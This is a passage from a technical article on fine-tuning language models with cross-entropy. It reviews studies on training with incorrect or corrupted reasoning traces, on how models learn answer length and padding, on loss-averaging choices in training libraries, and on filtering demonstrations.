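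Two further experiments fit this interpretation. In the first, the researchers selected problems that the student had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which gave 444 problems for an 8-billion-parameter model and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Training on many solutions to these problems improved the students about as much as training on the 3,000 random problems. In the second, the researchers trained students on science questions and tested them on maths. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 27.2 percent after training on correct science traces and 26.8 percent after training on incorrect ones, about the same as after training on maths.

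Yu and colleagues conclude that the students mostly learn how to reason, for instance how to split a problem into parts and carry a long derivation through to an answer, and that the particular facts in the traces matter less. Their example is the product

$$\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}$$

in which nearly everything cancels, leaving 2008/4 = 502. An incorrect trace recognises the pattern, writes out the factors and cancels them properly, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and arrives at 503/2. As the researchers acknowledge, many of their incorrect traces are nearly correct in this way, so the results apply to local errors and not to reasoning that has collapsed altogether.

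The comparison also doesn't control for problem difficulty. Most traces from easy problems went into the correct set, and most traces from hard problems went into the incorrect set, which was also 16 percent larger. Harder problems and more data could have offset some of the harm from the errors.

### A search task and deliberately corrupted traces

*Shape of Thought* controls better for difficulty, because it used one correct and one incorrect trace for the same problem wherever the teacher, Gemma 2 27B, had produced both. It also compared these traces with solutions written by people. On the MATH benchmark, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 17 percent after training on human solutions, 19 percent after incorrect traces and 23 percent after correct ones. On GSM8K, with only 594 examples of each kind, it scored 29 percent after human solutions, 40 percent after incorrect traces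 and 38 percent after correct ones.

Training on the human solutions is a weak baseline here. Without any fine-tuning, the same model scored 17 percent on MATH and 25 percent on GSM8K when its prompt contained four worked examples. The reported scores are also all inflated, because each is the best that its run reached on the test problems at any point.

Training on correct traces worked far better than training on incorrect ones on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, it can make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. The researchers trained on 7,131 traces of each kind and included incorrect traces only if their final expression followed the rules.

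| Student | Four examples in the prompt, no training | Incorrect traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 18% | 34% |

The incorrect traces helped, but produced only 23 to 36 percent of the improvement that correct traces did. This may be because a solver of this puzzle mostly needs to try combinations and notice whether one hits the target, and a failed trace shows a search that stopped too early. One published trace includes 63 − 6 = 57 but no way to make the 6, and its final answer is an expression that equals 31. A student model trained on such traces may learn the rules and the arithmetic, but also learn to submit answers that miss the target.

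The researchers then tested how much error a student tolerates. They asked the teacher for thoroughly bad solutions to MATH problems, mixed these with correct traces in different proportions, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on each mixture. One problem is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons of lemonade if 32 gallons take 24 lemons. The answer is 3, but the bad solution divides 24 by 32, multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26. The table also gives the average loss per token at the start of training, which measures how probable each kind of text was under the student before fine-tuning.

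| Training data | Accuracy on MATH | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Correct traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| Traces with a wrong final answer | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% thoroughly bad | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% thoroughly bad | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% thoroughly bad | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% thoroughly bad | 8% | 0.59 |

A model trained only on thoroughly bad solutions scored 8 percent, below the 12 percent that the untrained model scored without examples in its prompt. A model trained on ordinary incorrect traces scored 19 percent, about the same as one trained on a mixture in which a quarter of the solutions were thoroughly bad. All the answers in the thoroughly bad set and the ordinary incorrect set are wrong, so the share of wrong final answers is a poor guide to how much harm a dataset will do.

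A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. The researchers read ten of the teacher's traces with correct answers and ten with incorrect answers. Four of the traces with correct answers contained wrong reasoning, while six of those with incorrect answers had only minor problems. One task was to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. A trace with the correct answer, 9, counts the same three programmes three times. A trace with the wrong answer, 15, divides the task into the right three cases but counts six ways, rather than three, to choose two courses from three.

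### Filtering out wrong answers

These experiments compare datasets of only correct answers with datasets of only wrong ones. In practice, a developer has a mixture and must decide whether to filter it. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested the effect of filtering with teachers that were smaller than their students. The teachers, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, each wrote one solution to every problem in the harder part of the MATH training set. The table gives the students' average scores on five benchmarks, in percent.

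| Student | Teacher | Before training | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 billion | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7 billion | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14 billion | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Training on incorrect traces alone produced 65 to 83 percent of the gain from training on correct ones. Filtering helped all three students, even though it left them with fewer traces. Each problem had only one trace, so the correct and incorrect sets had no problems in common, and the incorrect set held the problems the teacher got wrong. The difference in gains may therefore reflect the problems as well as the errors. The averages are also noisy. One benchmark has 40 problems, which each model attempted once. On that benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 62.5 percent after training on correct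 traces and 42.5 percent after training on incorrect ones. That difference of eight problems accounts for four of the seven points between its averages.

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that removing traces with wrong answers from the training data lowered accuracy. They fine-tuned a reasoning model on 1,000 traces it had written itself, many of them shortened, then repeated the training with only the 421 traces that had led to a correct answer. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems fell from 50.0 to 43.3 percent (AIME 2025) and from 53.3 to 33.3 percent (HMMT 2025). They conclude that the incorrect traces contain valuable reasoning patterns.

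The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The filtered set was less than half the size of the full one, and its traces varied much less in length, because the filter had removed many long attempts at hard problems. A random selection of 421 traces would have been a fairer comparison. Each test also has only 30 problems, so the differences amount to two problems on one test and six on the other. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the full method scores 59.4 percent on AIME and 32.7 percent on HMMT with what appears to be the same model. The full method's HMMT score therefore differs between the two experiments by as much as the supposed effect of filtering. The model also did better on AIME before any fine-tuning, at 73.3 percent.

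*Hint Tuning* also leaves unclear what its incorrect traces ended with. The paper's formula for a training example puts the correct answer after the trace. If every example followed this formula, the students never trained on a wrong final answer.

Yu and colleagues tested small datasets more directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct traces and then adding five times as many incorrect ones. Accuracy rose from 20.4 to 26.4 percent. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces increased, so incorrect traces seem most useful when correct ones are scarce. The experiment doesn't show how they compare with an equal number of additional correct traces.

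### How much of the loss comes from an error

The arithmetic of the loss explains part of the puzzle. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens contains a single wrong token, to which the student gives a probability of 0.01. The loss on that token is $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6. If the other 999 tokens have an average loss of 0.3, the wrong token's share of the total is

$$\frac{4.6}{4.6 + 999 \times 0.3} \approx 1.5\%$$

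The wrong token accounts for an even smaller share of the total push on the logits. Its push is 0.99. A token with a loss of 0.3 has a probability of 0.74 and a push of 0.26, so if every other token were like this, the wrong token would account for about 0.4 percent of the total.

The wrong final answer adds little to this. Suppose the trace that gets 418 for 17 × 24, because of one wrong addition, ends with "The answer is 418". Under teacher forcing, 418 is already in the prefix when the model predicts the last line. That line therefore trains the model to copy the result of its calculation into its answer, as a correct trace would.

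The calculation shows only that most of the training signal in a trace that ends in a wrong answer comes from text that would be just as good in a correct trace. A token's share of the loss can differ from its influence on the model's answers, because a single wrong number can decide the result.

A model that imitated these traces perfectly would still never give a correct answer, since each trace contains a mistake. Suppose every solution has ten steps and every trace gets exactly one of them wrong, at random. At any step, nine traces out of ten are correct. To match the traces, the model would have to keep track of whether it had already made a mistake. If it had made no mistake so far, its chance of making one would have to be 1/10 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, and so on up to 1 at the tenth.

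A student that doesn't keep track might make a mistake with probability 1/10 at each step. When sampling, it would get all ten steps right with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent of the time. With greedy decoding, it would always be right. Learning to keep track would make the student always wrong, but it would lower the loss by only $-9 \ln 0.9$, or 0.95 per trace. That is about 0.3 percent of a total loss of 300, so training does little to teach this pattern.

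This example still predicts more harm than Yu and colleagues found. Their student models also sampled their answers, but those trained on incorrect traces were nearly as accurate as those trained on correct ones, so they can't have learned to make anywhere near one additional mistake per solution. One likely reason is that the traces went wrong in different places and ways, so the correct steps outweighed the scattered errors, as correct labels outweigh random wrong ones early in training.

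### Local mistakes and errors that spread

Traces that contain many errors affect training differently. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data with Algorithmic Chains of Thought* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) distinguishes local mistakes, such as a single miscalculation, from logical errors that corrupt all the steps after them. *Shape of Thought* summarises the paper as finding that language models tolerate large amounts of local mistakes but are highly sensitive to even small amounts of errors that spread.

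Imitation alone would produce such a difference. Suppose that 5 percent of the steps in ten-step solutions are wrong and that a student learns to make mistakes at the same rate. If no step uses the result of an earlier mistake, only a mistake in the last step makes the answer wrong, and the student is right 95 percent of the time. If every mistake makes the final answer wrong, the student has to get all ten steps right, which happens $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, of the time.

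The kind of error also affects what a student learns from the later steps. If a trace miscalculates 17 × 20 as 350 and then adds 68 to get 418, the addition is correct even though the result is wrong, so training on the trace teaches one false product and otherwise sound arithmetic. Training on the lemonade solution teaches several invalid operations, because multiplying by a square root and dividing by a cube root would be wrong whatever came before.

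Errors can also follow a pattern across many traces. This may explain why, in Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, students fine-tuned only on incorrect traces did much worse than those fine-tuned on correct ones. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answer questions about passages from SQuAD-v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, and sorted its traces by whether the answer matched the reference. They tested the students on BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes about, for example, age or religion.

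Both datasets include questions that the passage doesn't answer, where the correct response is to say so. For these questions, every trace with that response goes into the correct set, and every trace with a made-up answer goes into the incorrect set. A student trained on the incorrect set therefore sees many examples of the same kind of mistake and none of the right response. Much of the benefit of training on correct traces also came from these questions. On BBQ questions about age, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 15.8 to 75.8 percent when the passage didn't contain the answer, and from 77.8 to 93.3 percent when it did.

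The sorting rule can count a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently. Such mistakes would tend to improve the incorrect set, so they can't explain why the students trained on it did badly.

### Corrupted traces with correct answers

Other researchers have replaced the reasoning with something false or irrelevant but kept the correct final answer. These experiments test something different from those on wrong answers, because the answer tokens still train the model to answer correctly, but people sometimes cite the two together.

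In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) built such traces for questions about a given text. Each trace first names the type of question, then quotes the relevant fact. In one example, the text lists a man's employers and the dates he worked for each, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace labels the question as one about an event "during" another and quotes the line that puts him at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The researchers corrupted the trace by substituting a wrong question type and an irrelevant fact, but kept the correct answer after it.

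One study fine-tuned two small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, on three datasets. Training on corrupted traces didn't consistently lower the accuracy of the answers. The models imitated the corruption but often answered correctly anyway. For example, when asked about Haigazian University, one model quoted a line about a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then correctly named the museum. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 percent of the test problems.

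The loss explains this without invoking reasoning. The corrupted trace contains no useful information about the answer, so the model can lower its loss on the answer only by relying on the question and the text, which are still in the prefix. Those are enough for this task. On the questions about overlapping periods, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 6.4 percent to 60.3 percent after training on questions and answers without traces.

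In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar result with models trained to find paths through mazes. They paired each maze and its correct solution with a search trace from a different maze. The resulting models were about as accurate as models trained on the proper traces, and in some cases more accurate. The experiments with mazes and with questions about texts both show that a model can learn correct answers while it learns to write useless reasoning. They provide no evidence that a model can learn correct answers from wrong ones, which is what Yu and colleagues tested.

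The difference matters when a developer filters a dataset with an answer key. The filter would keep all of the corrupted traces in these experiments, because their answers are correct. A model trained on them might score well and still show its users reasoning that has nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

### Testing the explanations

Yu and colleagues explain their results by the structure that correct and incorrect traces share. Yuan and colleagues provide some independent support by showing that how a teacher sets out its reasoning can matter more than how often it is right. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter student separately on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning and from a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not. The larger teacher scored 42.5 percent on the 40 competition problems and the smaller one 27.5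 percent, but the student scored 71.2 percent on MATH after learning from the smaller teacher and 67.2 percent after learning from the larger one.

Outward form alone isn't enough to make incorrect solutions useful for training, however. The lemonade solution is also written step by step, with a statement of the plan and a clearly marked final answer, yet training on such solutions made Gemma 2 2B worse. If shared structure explains why incorrect traces help, that structure has to include mostly valid steps.

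*Shape of Thought* gives more weight to how closely a trace resembles what the student would write. As evidence, it reports an experiment in which Gemma 2 27B paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH from 17 to 20 percent for the 2-billion-parameter student and from 30 to 37 percent for a 9-billion-parameter one. But the paraphrases were only slightly more familiar to the student, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 3.87, compared with 4.00 for the originals. In the published example, the paraphrase also spells out a formula that the human solution uses without comment and adds a standard closing line with the final answer. Clearer steps or a more consistent format could have produced some of the improvement.

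The student's familiarity with model-written text may explain why incorrect traces by a model can be more useful than correct solutions by people. It can't explain why incorrect traces are nearly as useful as correct ones by the same teacher, since both are about equally familiar to the student, with starting losses of 0.58 and 0.57. Familiarity also doesn't make up for bad content, since the thoroughly bad solutions started at almost the same loss and ended 15 points behind the correct traces. An experiment by Yu and colleagues also suggests that familiarity doesn't explain the small gap between correct and incorrect traces. Their Qwen students scored about four points lower with a Gemma teacher than with the Qwen teacher, which could reflect less familiar text or a different quality of teaching, but the gap between correct and incorrect traces stayed below one point.

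None of these experiments isolates the effect of scattered errors. The incorrect traces in Yu and colleagues' data mostly have sound structure, resemble the student's own writing and probably go wrong in many different ways, so all three explanations predict that they will help. Kabra and colleagues' results suggest that a repeated kind of error does more harm, but their study also differs in its task, models and measure of success. A direct test would plant one mistake in each of several thousand otherwise correct traces and carry it through to the final answer. The mistakes would all be different in one version of the dataset, while every trace in the other would contain the same one, such as dropping a minus sign when multiplying out a bracket. The structure, the familiarity of the text and the number of errors would be nearly the same in both versions, so any difference between the students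 trained on them would come from the pattern of the mistakes.

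## Long and padded answers

An answer key can't detect padding, which tends to follow a pattern. A demonstrator who opens one answer with background and ends it by offering further help will probably do the same in the next, and a model can learn this habit as readily as a repeated error. The cross-entropy loss has no term for length, but it trains the model to predict where each demonstration ends.

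### Learning when to stop

A model stops writing when it produces the end-of-sequence token. In training, this token is the target only at the end of each demonstration. At every earlier position, the gradient lowers the token's logit, as it does for any other token that isn't the target.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a model that ignores the text and stops with the same probability $p$ at every position. For a demonstration of $n$ tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, the part of the loss that depends on stopping is

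$$-(n-1)\log(1-p) - \log p$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/n$. If the demonstrations vary in length, $n$ becomes their average. Demonstrations averaging 100 tokens therefore teach this model to stop with a probability of 1 percent per token, and demonstrations averaging 300 tokens teach it 0.33 percent. The answers it generates then have the same average length as the demonstrations. If a model that stops with a probability of 1 percent trains on a 300-token demonstration, 299 positions each push the stopping logit down by 0.01 and the last one pushes it up by 0.99, for a net push of 2 downwards.

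A real model stops at particular places, such as the end of a sentence that completes the answer. If 70 percent of demonstrators stop after "The capital is Canberra." and the rest continue, the loss is lowest when the model stops there 70 percent of the time. If only 40 percent stop, whether the model stops under greedy decoding depends on how the others continue. If their next words are split evenly between "It", "Australia" and "The", each has a probability of 20 percent, and the model still stops. If they all continue with "I hope this helps", the model always adds the phrase. Demonstrations from a single model are more likely to share such a stock phrase than demonstrations from many people.

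Software settings can also prevent a model from learning when to stop. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation, this widely used fine-tuning tool limits each example to 1,024 tokens by default and cuts off the end of longer ones. A shortened example loses its end-of-sequence token, so it trains the model only to continue. The documentation also warns that for some base models, developers must select the end token that matches the chat format, or the answers may not end properly.

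Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, can instead learn to end their answers too early. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) trains one such model, LLaDA, by filling the space after short answers with end-of-sequence tokens and including these in the loss. It reports that this is how LLaDA learns to control the length of its answers. But *BackPlay* (2026) describes how, when most answers are much shorter than the space available, these tokens dominate the training targets and the model stops too early. To prevent this, it trains on only the first 16 end-of-sequence tokens after each answer.

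### How padding can lower the average loss

Stock phrases are usually easy to predict once they have begun. Suppose a ten-token answer has a total loss of 8, or 0.80 per token, leaving out the end-of-sequence token. The demonstrator then adds 40 tokens of filler. The first of these has a loss of 3.0, because the model assigned a high probability to the answer ending there, and the other 39 have an average loss of 0.13. The total loss doubles to about 16, but the average falls to 0.32. A developer who compared the two versions by average loss would prefer the padded one, although it is no more accurate and five times as long.

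A model trained with cross-entropy learns to pad only because its targets are padded. Under teacher forcing, the demonstrations fix the length of the text, so the model can't reduce its loss by writing more. Much of the training signal for padding comes from the first token of filler. If the model gave the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.6 at that point, the demonstration pushes that token's logit down with a gradient of 0.6. The gradients at the following tokens are small because the model already predicts them well.

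The average loss on a long reasoning trace can hide the few tokens that are hard to predict. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined the loss on each token of traces by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. After fine-tuning, a small portion of tokens had a distinctly high loss and supplied most of the training signal. A selected group of key reasoning tokens had an average loss of 1.53 in the DeepSeek traces and 1.78 in the OpenAI traces, well above the overall averages. However, a token with a low loss isn't necessarily filler. An intermediate result copied into the next line is also easy to predict, and the rest of the calculation may depend on copying it correctly.

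### How averaging weights long and short answers

Developers usually train on a batch of several answers at once, and they have to combine the token losses into one number. Let $n_c$ be the number of tokens in answer $c$, $\ell_{c,t}$ the loss on its token $t$, and $B$ the number of answers in the batch. The two main options are a mean over all tokens and a mean per answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_c \sum_t \ell_{c,t}}{\sum_c n_c} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_c \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_t \ell_{c,t}$$

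The table shows the weights for a batch with one answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 50.

| | Weight of a token in the long answer | Weight of a token in the short answer | Long answer's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 1/1,050 | 1/1,050 | 95% |
| Mean per answer | 1/2,000 | 1/100 | 50% |

When the loss is averaged within each answer first, a token in the 50-token answer weighs 20 times as much as a token in the 1,000-token answer. This includes the end-of-sequence token, so the choice of average can change the length a model learns. For the model with a constant chance of stopping, averaging over all tokens gives an optimal stopping probability of 2/1,050 and a mean answer length of 525 tokens, which is also the mean length of the two demonstrations. Averaging per answer gives an optimal probability of 1.05 percent, the mean of 1/1,000 and 1/50, and a mean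 answer length of only about 95 tokens.

The distortion also affects models that take the text into account. Suppose both answers are to the same question and begin with the same 49 tokens, then the short one ends and the long one continues. With a mean over tokens, the optimal probability of stopping at that point is 50 percent, which matches the demonstrators. With a mean per answer, it is 20/21, or about 95 percent, so a model that minimizes the loss stops there more often than the demonstrators did. But if the model can tell from the prompt alone which answer should be long, and is flexible enough to fit both, the optimum is the same under either average.

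*LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a report on another diffusion model, describes the same trade-off. The model's fine-tuning examples varied in length by up to about 100 times. The developers observed that averaging the loss over tokens lets long examples dominate, while averaging it per example encourages brevity, so they introduced a weighting that balances the two.

NVIDIA's developers fine-tuned *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in two stages, because a single stage had made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The first stage used a mean over tokens, to develop strong reasoning. The second used a mean per conversation, to stop long outputs from dominating the loss. They report that the second stage restored performance on the affected tasks and preserved the model's reasoning. That stage also added examples of up to 512,000 tokens and used smaller batches, so the change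 of average may not fully explain the improvement.

### What training libraries do by default

Fine-tuning libraries mostly average the loss over tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a guide to its Transformers library, the training program divides the summed loss by the number of predicted tokens in all the mini-batches that make up one update. Hugging Face's fine-tuning tool also counts tokens across all processors by default. XTuner, another open-source library, defaults to "token" and offers a mean per sample as an alternative, according to its *Loss Function* documentation.

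Software for large-scale training is less uniform. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* requires each loss function to declare whether it works by token or by sequence. NVIDIA's *Training Entry Points* describes a standard pattern that averages the loss over microbatches, the small groups of examples that a processor handles at one time. For sequences of varying length, it recommends a second pattern that also counts tokens. AMD's *Megatron backend configuration reference* leaves per-token averaging off by default. This default makes little difference when all sequences have the same length, as is common in pretraining, but it can matter if a developer keeps it for fine-tuning on answers.

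A developer who intends to weight all tokens equally may fail to do so. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) acknowledges that its training program had been averaging the mean losses of separate mini-batches. In an example from NVIDIA, one mini-batch has 10 tokens and another has 6. Averaging their means gives each token in the first a weight of 1/20 and each token in the second a weight of 1/12, instead of 1/16 for all of them. When each mini-batch contains one answer, this is the same as averaging the loss within each answer and then across answers. Hugging Face corrected the error in October 2024, but earlier fine-tuning runs may have given short answers more weight than their developers realised.

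### Models that copy the length of their demonstrations

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues argued in *Long Is More for Alignment* that long demonstrations are a good choice for teaching a model to follow instructions. They selected the 1,000 longest answers from public datasets such as Alpaca and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. Language models acting as judges preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of models trained on demonstrations that people or another model had selected for quality.

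This is weak evidence that length improves answers. A model trained on long answers tends to write long answers, and judges tend to favour them, as the human raters did in experiments by Stiennon and colleagues. Selecting examples by length also changes which questions the model is trained on, since a request for an essay is more likely to be included than a request for the name of a capital city. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more demanding tasks.

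Reasoning models have made the drawbacks of long answers more obvious. Summarising earlier work, *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that students trained on a reasoning model's traces copy its redundant checks, detours and repetitions, which take time but don't improve performance much. The clearest evidence that students learn length from their demonstrations comes from experiments that deliberately change how long the demonstrations are. For *Compress-Distill* (2026), researchers collected correct traces from a large teacher, had other models shorten them, and fine-tuned students on the original traces, the shortened ones or the bare answers. Training on the shortened traces took 12 to 30 percent as many tokens as training on the originals, and the students' own reasoning became 3 to 19 times shorter.

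In 48 training runs, students trained on the rewritten traces were also less accurate than those trained on the originals, at every model size and with both teachers tested. Training on bare answers was cheapest and gave the worst accuracy. Shortening traces may still be worthwhile for a developer who needs a cheap model, but these results don't support treating everything a summariser can cut as padding.

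### Fine-tuning on shorter correct traces

Developers can also select short traces instead of rewriting long ones. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when a reasoning model attempts the same problem several times, the shortest trace is often more reliable than the longest. This suggests that developers can find short traces that are correct, though it doesn't prove that brevity causes accuracy, because a model may also write more when its reasoning has gone wrong. NVIDIA's developers selected traces similarly for questions about long documents in the Nemotron 3 Super data, generating eight per question and keeping the shortest of those that reached the most common answer.

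Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured what such selection does to Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model made four attempts at each problem, each limited to about 8,000 tokens. Lorup kept the two shortest attempts that were correct and complete, and fine-tuned the model on them. About 9 percent of the demonstrations were instead correct answers that the model wrote after reading its own four attempts. Lorup then repeated the procedure with the fine-tuned model and new problems. Each round used fewer than 5,000 demonstrations.

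With reasoning limited to about 32,000 tokens, training reduced the average output on 8,983 test problems from 11,600 to 7,600 tokens, while accuracy hardly changed, from 82.2 to 82.0 percent. The original model reached the limit on 544 problems and the concise model on 151, so the limit could hide an advantage of longer reasoning. Lorup therefore also let the interrupted traces continue to about 80,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many more or fewer problems the concise model then solved than the original.

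| Test problems | Average tokens | Accuracy with the 32,000-token limit | Difference in problems solved with the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (279) | 26,900 → 21,400 | 68.1% → 69.2% | −15 |
| Hard problems from MATH (397) | 11,800 → 7,600 | 98.2% → 97.0% | −5 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions (600) | 15,600 → 9,800 | 59.0% → 58.7% | −5 |
| MMLU-Pro, questions in many subjects (5,432) | 10,300 → 6,600 | 82.9% → 82.6% | −12 |

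Only the difference on competition maths is larger than chance would easily explain. The first three groups make up Lorup's set of 1,276 hard problems, on which the concise model solved 25 fewer in total. The training data may have contributed to this loss. Every attempt the model learned from had to finish within about 8,000 tokens, whereas the original model used an average of 26,900 on competition problems, so problems that need long reasoning would rarely have produced a demonstration.

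Lorup also tried to locate the part of a trace that the model could do without. He made the model state an answer after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning and treated the answer as fixed once it no longer changed. On the hard problems, 54 percent of the original model's reasoning tokens came after this point, compared with 41 percent of the concise model's. Across the hard set and a second test set, 86 percent of the tokens saved by training came from after the answer was fixed.

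No one can tell while the original model is generating whether its answer will change later. Stopping it as soon as three stated answers in a row agreed lowered its accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 points. Some reasoning that looks redundant at the time therefore leads to a correction, and text that repeats an established answer can be a useful check.

How much the training shortens output also depends on the model. When Lorup applied the same training to Olmo-3-7B-Think, its output on the development problems shrank by only 3 percent, and accuracy went from 69.4 to 70.0 percent, a difference within the margin of error. He suggests that the procedure shortens output most for models that are already especially verbose.

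### When a shorter trace leaves out needed work

The contrast between Lorup's results and those of *Compress-Distill* may come from how the traces became short. Lorup's model had written each short trace itself, in an attempt that led to the right answer, so the trace contained enough steps for that model. A summariser can delete a step that the student needs. (The two experiments also differ in another way, since Lorup's model could already reason at length before training.)

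Under teacher forcing, such a deletion can make the remaining tokens harder to predict. In a full trace for 17 × 24, the partial products 340 and 68 are already in the prefix when the model predicts "408", so it needs only one addition. If a summariser shortens the trace to "17 × 24 = 408", the model has to predict the product directly from the question. A large model may manage this, but a small one may learn to write a number without working it out. That would fit the poor results Dhanakshirur and colleagues got when they trained a model to write only the final number.

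*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its failed attempts to fine-tune on compressed traces. It argues that compressing a trace after it has been generated can remove steps that later steps depend on. The paper recommends reinforcement learning on complete traces instead, because the model then gets feedback on reasoning that still works as a whole.

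Length and verbosity are therefore different properties. A proof with every step written out may be long without being padded, and an answer of only two sentences can contain an unnecessary one. Lorup's test has no equivalent for explanations written for people, because their purpose isn't only to reach a final answer. A paragraph on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne is padding if the reader asked for the name of Australia's capital, but useful if they asked why Australia chose Canberra.

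### Ending the answer when a check succeeds

A developer can change which text comes before the end-of-sequence token instead of selecting shorter traces. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) first examined how four existing reasoning models use their tokens. Checking and revising took up most of the traces, but more than 90 percent of revisions did not change whether the answer was right.

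Han and colleagues then wrote demonstrations that consist of a first answer, a critique and, if needed, a revision. If the critique confirms that the answer is correct, the end-of-sequence token follows immediately. If the critique finds an error, a revision follows instead. They call this dynamic termination supervision. They also mask wrong first answers out of the loss.

The loss is still cross-entropy. The demonstrations place the stopping token after a favourable verdict and a revision after an unfavourable one, so the model can predict from its prefix whether to stop. In ordinary long traces, further checks often follow a correct answer, so the model learns to continue even when nothing remains to be done.

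When Han and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without this supervision, the model often stopped too early, and its scores on hard benchmarks dropped sharply. The method therefore also teaches a model to continue when it should. With the complete method, the same model's outputs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, were on average nearly 50 percent shorter than with common alternatives.

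The complete method includes two stages of reinforcement learning, so the shorter output can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning alone | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.1% | 26.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 29.2% | 34.3% |

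Fine-tuning alone made both Qwen models worse. One likely reason is that the verdicts in the demonstrations were more reliable than those the models wrote themselves. The researchers knew the correct answers when they built the data, so a favourable verdict there always followed a correct answer. After fine-tuning, only about half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own answers to maths problems that it approved were correct. The model had learned to stop after approving an answer, but it often approved a wrong one. The first stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards accurate verdicts, raised the share of approved answers that were correct to 75 percent.

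## Ways to make training sensitive to quality

Cross-entropy depends only on the demonstrated tokens and the probabilities the model gives them, so information about quality has to come from somewhere else. A developer can use that information to choose demonstrations, mask or label parts of them, change the loss, or score the model's own answers.

### Filtering the demonstrations

Developers of reasoning models generally delete traces with wrong answers before training. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) started with a public dataset of 2.6 million unverified maths traces by DeepSeek-R1. They used a program to compare each final answer with the known one, and nearly 2 million traces passed. This check takes little compute, but it requires a known answer for every problem, and here it removed almost a quarter of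 the data.

Filtering may delete some useful text. It helped the student models that Yuan and colleagues trained, but when Yu and colleagues had only 512 correct traces, adding incorrect ones helped.

A filter also removes every problem that the teacher never solves. This loss of variety may matter less than expected. Yu and colleagues varied the number of distinct problems from 500 to 16,000 while keeping the total number of attempts roughly constant, with 128 attempts at each problem in the smallest set and 4 in the largest. They kept only the correct traces and trained four models on them. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks hardly changed for any of the models. But all of the sets lacked problems that the teacher couldn't solve, so the experiment doesn't show what those problems would have added.

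For tasks without an answer key, a person or a model has to judge the demonstrations, and the judge will accept some flawed ones and reject some sound ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 demonstrations are flawed, and the judge rejects 80 percent of the flawed ones and 10 percent of the sound ones. That leaves 40 flawed and 720 sound demonstrations, so the error rate falls from 20 to about 5 percent. A third of the 240 rejected demonstrations are sound. The 40 remaining flawed demonstrations are not a random sample of the original 200, because they are the ones the judge missed. If they have something in common, such as a confident tone, the model trained on them can learn it.

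### Keeping a mistake in the prefix but out of the loss

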